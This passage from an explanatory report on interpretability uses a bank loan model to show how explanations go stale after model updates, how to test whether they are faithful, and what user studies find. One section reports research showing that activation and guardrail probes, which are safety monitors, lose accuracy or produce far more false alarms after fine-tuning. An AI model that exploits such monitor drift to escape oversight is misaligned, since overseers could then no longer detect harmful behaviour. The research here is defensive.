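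A component inventory applies that idea to an AI system by listing each part, its version, its supplier and what depends on it. To keep explanations accurate, developers should also record what each interface value means and which explanations use it. If the credit agency changes its definition of a late payment, the bank can then look up every letter template and screen that quotes the late-payment count.

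Developers publish little about how their models' outputs can be explained. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. More than 90 per cent described the model's architecture, but over 80 per cent did not mention interpretability. The researchers also used language models to score the public documentation of 50 models. Leading developers such as xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80 per cent, and most providers scored below 60 per cent. But the scoring scheme has no item for interpretability, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that anyone could explain the model's outputs.

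*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave 13 companies an average score of about 41 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95. Evidence from 2026 is thinner. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also describes weak coverage of limitations and evaluation procedures, but relies on earlier studies for this. Mamirov and colleagues add that developers rarely revise their documentation after major updates.

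### How a true explanation becomes false

Suppose the bank retrains its original weighted sum on new data. The weight on the debt ratio changes from −3.0 to −4.5, and the weight on late payments from −0.8 to −0.5.

| Refused applicant | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Debt ratio of 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Two late payments | −1.6 | −1.0 |
| Accounts six years old | 0.6 | 0.6 |
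| Score | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Score without late payments | 0.4 | −0.2 |

The applicant's score is the same, so monitoring the outputs would not flag this case. The bank had told the applicant in its letter that it would have approved the loan with no late payments. That is still true of the old decision, but if the applicant waits until the late payments drop off the record and reapplies, the new model will refuse the loan again.

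*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured a similar effect in a fraud detector. Each explanation ranked the features behind a transaction's score, and Ozechi replaced the top five with typical values to see how far the score moved. In retrained detectors, replacing the features ranked highest by the original detector's explanations moved the score only 72 to 77 per cent as far as replacing those ranked highest by new explanations, though still much further than replacing random features. The study covers one dataset and one kind of detector, but Ozechi's advice to regenerate explanations after every update is easy to follow when software can read the contributions directly.

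Probes can fail more abruptly. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two language models, updated the models and ran the same probes again. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 1 to 3 per cent of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43 to 54 per cent. Retraining the probes recovered most of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Recovery was less complete in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), where reinforcement learning on coding tasks lowered a fixed probe's score from 0.864 to 0.714 and retraining raised it only to 0.792.

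AUC can also miss the problem. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set probe thresholds to give false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless prompts. After one model update, the rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent, the largest increase in 18 comparisons, although AUC never changed by more than 0.006. AUC measures only how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so it stays the same if an update raises every score by the same amount, even though more harmless prompts then cross the threshold. In the first nine comparisons, resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts restored the intended rate without new labels.

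The names of SAE features can go out of date as well. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned a small language model and compared its internal values before and after. In one late layer, the values pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.96 out of 1, but the similarity of the SAE's features was only 0.557. Chopra did not retrain the SAE, and part of the difference may come from the SAE itself, because a tiny change can push a feature below its threshold and switch it off.

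Changing a definition can also make an explanation false. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes using the exact change to find the past records it affects. If the bank lowers its limit for a late payment from 30 days to 15, the affected records are those with payments 16 to 30 days late.

### What should trigger a new check

| Change | What may become false | Check |
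|---|---|---|
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Contributions, advice, concept labels and probe results | Repeat all the acceptance tests |
| Quantisation | Mainly results near a threshold | Measure errors at the threshold in use |
| New data supplier or definition | The meaning of an input or concept | Recalculate the affected records and retest the model |
| Gradual change in the inputs | Explanations of unfamiliar cases | Repeat the tests on recent cases |

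Developers can limit how much they have to recheck after an update by leaving part of the model unchanged. *Tree of Concepts* (2026) describes a clinical model whose concept vocabulary stays fixed while developers update the part that predicts outcomes from the concepts. The concepts keep their definitions, although their contributions to the predictions may change.

The bank could also keep a few hundred past applications and compare every term in their scores before and after each update. *Delta-Audit* (2025) proposes comparing attributions between model versions in this way. For the refused applicant, the comparison would show the late-payment term shrinking from −1.6 to −1.0 even though the total stayed at −1.2. The bank would then know to withdraw its old advice or honour it for a stated period.

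## Testing whether the explanations are true and useful

Comparing explanations before and after an update shows whether they have changed, but not whether they were correct. Developers also have to test separately whether an explanation matches the system and whether it helps a person do something, because a log of 112,000 concept contributions could be exact and still help nobody, and a short, clear letter could be wrong.

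### Predict, change, compare

The agreement condition, one of the five that Madsen and colleagues set, can be turned into a test:

1. Choose a tolerance and a set of changes, and use the explanation alone to calculate what each change should do to the output.
2. Make each change and run the system.
3. Compare the predicted effect with the actual one.
4. Repeat this on held-out cases, meaning cases that nobody used to build the explanation.

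Suppose the bank uses an opaque model in which a debt ratio of d contributes −5d² to the score, though the bank's analysts don't know this. An explanation tool measures the slope at the refused applicant's ratio of 0.4 and reports that each 0.1 drop in the ratio raises the score by 0.4. The bank sets the tolerance at 0.1.

| New debt ratio | Predicted rise in score | Actual rise | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
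| 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.078 | 0.002 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The explanation passes the test for the two small changes and fails it for the two large ones. If the applicant's score is −1.2, the explanation implies that clearing all debts would raise it to 0.4, enough for the loan. It would actually rise only to −0.4, and the bank would refuse again.

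The tool measured the slope correctly, but Madsen and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not push a model's output to change linearly with its inputs. The bank could still use this explanation if it came with the range over which it holds. The error is five times the square of the change, so it stays within the tolerance for changes of up to about 0.14.

Held-out cases matter because an analyst can adjust an explanation until it fits any fifty applicants. The bank should report the worst errors as well as the average error, because the average can be low even when the explanation fails for one group of applicants. Its tests should also include changes that ought to affect the decision. If 90 of 100 test changes have no effect, an explanation that always predicts no effect will be right 90 times.

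The bracket-counting circuit passed a demanding version of this test. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that the full model's errors on long lists closely followed the internal value they had identified from the circuit as the cause.

### Choosing a neutral value

Many tests remove a part of the system. If that part is a number, the tester has to replace it with a neutral value, and the choice of value can reverse the result. In the original loan formula, the refused applicant's six-year account age adds 0.6 to the score. Setting the age to zero lowers the score from −1.2 to −1.8, so account age seems to have helped the applicant. Setting it to the average of eight years raises the score to −1.0, so account age seems to have hurt. Both results are correct, because six years is better than no history but worse than average.

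An average can also be a value that never occurs. In the string-closing circuit, the neuron that records the type of quotation mark would average near zero, which doesn't correspond to either type. A tester can avoid this by substituting the value from another case chosen at random and repeating the test many times. The result may differ from the one obtained with the average. Suppose half of the bank's applicants have a debt ratio of 0.1 and half have 0.5. In the opaque model, the average ratio of 0.3 contributes −0.45, but the contributions of 0.1 and 0.5 average −0.65.

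Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced internal values with averages in their tests, but they think full confidence in a circuit would require some form of causal scrubbing. In this method, the tester replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

Developers should choose a neutral value that suits their question before the test, then repeat the test with a different value. An applicant who asks whom they were compared with needs the average, while an engineer who wants to know whether a network can work without a unit may prefer zero.

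### Retraining with other random seeds

Neural network training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. Like additive models, equally accurate networks can differ internally. Madsen and colleagues cite research in which such models gave contradictory attributions for the same input.

Suppose the bank trains five equally accurate networks, and late payments contribute −1.6, −1.5, −0.4, −1.7 and −1.4 to the refused applicant's score. The bank shouldn't tell a regulator that any accurate model of its borrowers would penalise this applicant heavily for late payments, because the third network doesn't.

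Madsen and colleagues argue that a built-in interface reduces this problem because every training run uses the same concept labels, neutral value and way of adding up contributions. That makes the runs easier to compare, but the size of each contribution can still vary between runs.

### When several explanations fit one network

Even a single trained network can have many explanations that pass the usual tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for a computer to check every possible explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this by checking for "either input, but not both", or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

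The network had two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers first found 85 circuits that still gave every correct answer with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could assign logical operations to the units of each circuit in about 536 consistent ways. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding units. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

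Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number but still left more than one. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

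These counts overstate how many explanations really differ, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. The networks are also tiny compared with a language model. Still, the results show that more than one explanation can pass the same test. Choosing the simplest circuit didn't narrow the explanations to one in these experiments either.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit a system's behavior. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if people can use it to predict and control the system. That standard is reasonable for advice to a loan applicant, which the bank can check by rerunning the model. It is riskier for claims about how a system will behave in unfamiliar conditions, where explanations that have made the same predictions so far may make different ones. Developers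 should look for a change whose effects the explanations predict differently, and test it. If they can't find one, they should claim only what the explanations have in common.

### Three ways to test usefulness

*The Standard Interpretable Model* separates claims about a model's formal properties, which mathematics or measurement can settle, from claims about what people can do with it, which need user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, proposed three kinds of evaluation:

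| Evaluation | Who takes part | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users, on the real task or part of it | Loan clerks look for mistakes in applications |
| Human-grounded | Often lay people, on a simplified task | Volunteers use an explanation to predict a score |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program counts the terms in the model |

Application-grounded evaluation gives the strongest evidence but takes the most time and money. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people.

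In human-grounded evaluation, participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or work out what would have to change to get a different output. The last task is closest to what a refused applicant needs. Choosing between explanations gives weaker evidence, because people can prefer one that misleads them.

Functionally grounded evaluation takes few resources, but it is informative only if studies with people have already linked its measure to understanding. Gao and colleagues found in their survey of interpretable language models that evaluations rely mainly on measures such as sparsity, which don't reliably reflect whether people can interpret a model. *Clarity* (2026), a paper on concept bottlenecks, describes one way to check such a measure. Participants saw up to 70 of a model's concepts, coloured green if they supported the prediction and red if they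 opposed it, and judged from these alone whether the model was right. The researchers then compared these judgements with their automatic score.

### Clear models and unnoticed mistakes

The best-known user study of interpretable models, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), found that a clear model can make its mistakes harder to notice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. In the main comparison, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments and nearly always the same predictions, so differences in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

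Participants in the first experiment guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. They also rated their confidence in their model 0.25 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people with the opaque eight-feature model did. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely, even though the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments.

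The researchers then showed an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did visible weights reduce correction of the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original design | Yes |
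| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The fourth experiment supports this, because a warning that drew attention to the layout removed the difference. The results show that a person can understand a model well enough to predict its output and still fail to notice when it is wrong. But they come from lay people using one kind of model, and from only a few strange apartments, so they don't show that transparency generally hides mistakes.

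The researchers suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding the model's details until someone asks for them. Their experiments directly support only flagging unusual cases. A bank could try all three with its clerks, who might otherwise study five contributions to a score and miss an impossible account age.

### Recent studies of concept bottlenecks

The concepts in a concept bottleneck are easier to check than weights, because a person can compare "striped chest" with the photograph. But the early results on correcting concepts came from simulated experts who never made mistakes. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested the models with real people. Twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images, and 104 lay people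 played blackjack with a model's advice.

People agreed with the model more when they had concept explanations, but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. Their trust was sometimes misplaced. Seven of the twelve medical participants changed at least one concept, making 93 changes, but only 14 changed the model's diagnosis. There were only 13 people in each blackjack group, and no group of medical participants worked without explanations, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

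*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with 705 people across two studies. In one study, participants had to identify fraudulent emails, and in the other they had to tell apart two species of sparrow. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The models used only six concepts so that people could check them all. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

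| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Prediction only | 81 | 79 |
| Prediction and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Prediction and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Concepts improved accuracy compared with no help, but they did not significantly improve it compared with the prediction alone in either study. They had a clearer effect when the model was wrong about an email. People who saw its concepts but couldn't change them judged 68 per cent of these emails correctly, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the prediction. This is the opposite of what happened with the apartments, possibly because people could check the concepts against the email itself.

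People generally changed more of the concepts that the model had wrong than of those it had right. In the sparrow study, they changed 33 per cent of the wrong concepts and 5 per cent of the right ones. But about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. When Bogani and colleagues excluded these people from the sparrow study, accuracy among the remaining participants who could change concepts rose to 86 per cent, significantly above the 79 per cent for the prediction alone.

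Bogani and colleagues conclude that interactive concepts can help if the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and people use them. The first two conditions are plausible, but the two studies differed in both at once, so the results can't separate their effects. The 86 per cent figure should also be treated with caution, because people who choose to change concepts may be more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding inactive participants made no difference with the emails. That weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, since being careful may help more with sparrows than with emails. A better test would randomly assign some participants to check every concept before answering.

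### Testing the whole system

Components that pass their own tests can still fail together. Suppose the bank's weighted sum correctly shows that the refused applicant would score 0.4 with no late payments, and the letter generator correctly states that this is above the cut-off. A separate affordability rule, also working as intended, refuses anyone with a debt ratio above 0.35. The applicant's ratio is 0.4, so the bank would still refuse the loan, and the letter's advice is false. Only a test that submits the changed application to the whole system would reveal the error.

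*The Standard Interpretable Model* reports a similar failure in small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 named concepts. Adding an unrestricted residual channel made the models much better at predicting text, and they still identified the concepts accurately. But changing a concept had only about a third as much effect on the next word as in a model without the residual. A developer who tested only concept accuracy and prediction quality would have missed this loss. A design that shields the concept-based part from the residual kept about twice as much of the effect as the unrestricted design.

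Developers should also test the system with the people who use it, comparing the accuracy of the person alone, the system alone and the two together. In the sparrow study, people averaged 73 per cent without help, the model alone was right about 80 per cent of the items, and people who could change its concepts reached 83 per cent. In the first two apartment experiments, people with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone on typical apartments.

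Before launch, a hospital or bank could test whether explanations help staff catch mistakes. A bank might put wrong credit records into 50 of 500 test applications and randomly assign clerks to work with or without explanations. It would then count how many wrong records each group caught and how many correct decisions each group overturned. It needs both counts because a clerk who overturned every decision would catch all the mistakes.

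### What would refute each claim

Developers should write down in advance what result would make them withdraw a claim, and how large a difference would count.

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| "The explanation predicts what a change will do." | On held-out cases, the actual effect falls outside the tolerance |
| "The model doesn't need this part." | Replacing its value with values from other cases makes the predictions worse |
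| "Any accurate model would give these reasons." | An equally accurate model trained with another seed gives different ones |
| "This circuit is the only explanation." | An incompatible circuit passes the same tests |
| "People understand the model." | They predict its outputs no better than people who have seen only past outputs |
| "The explanation helps staff catch mistakes." | Staff who see only the prediction catch just as many |
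| "Experts can safely correct the concepts." | Accurate corrections to one or two concepts make the answers worse |
| "This advice will get the applicant a loan." | The whole system refuses an application that follows it |
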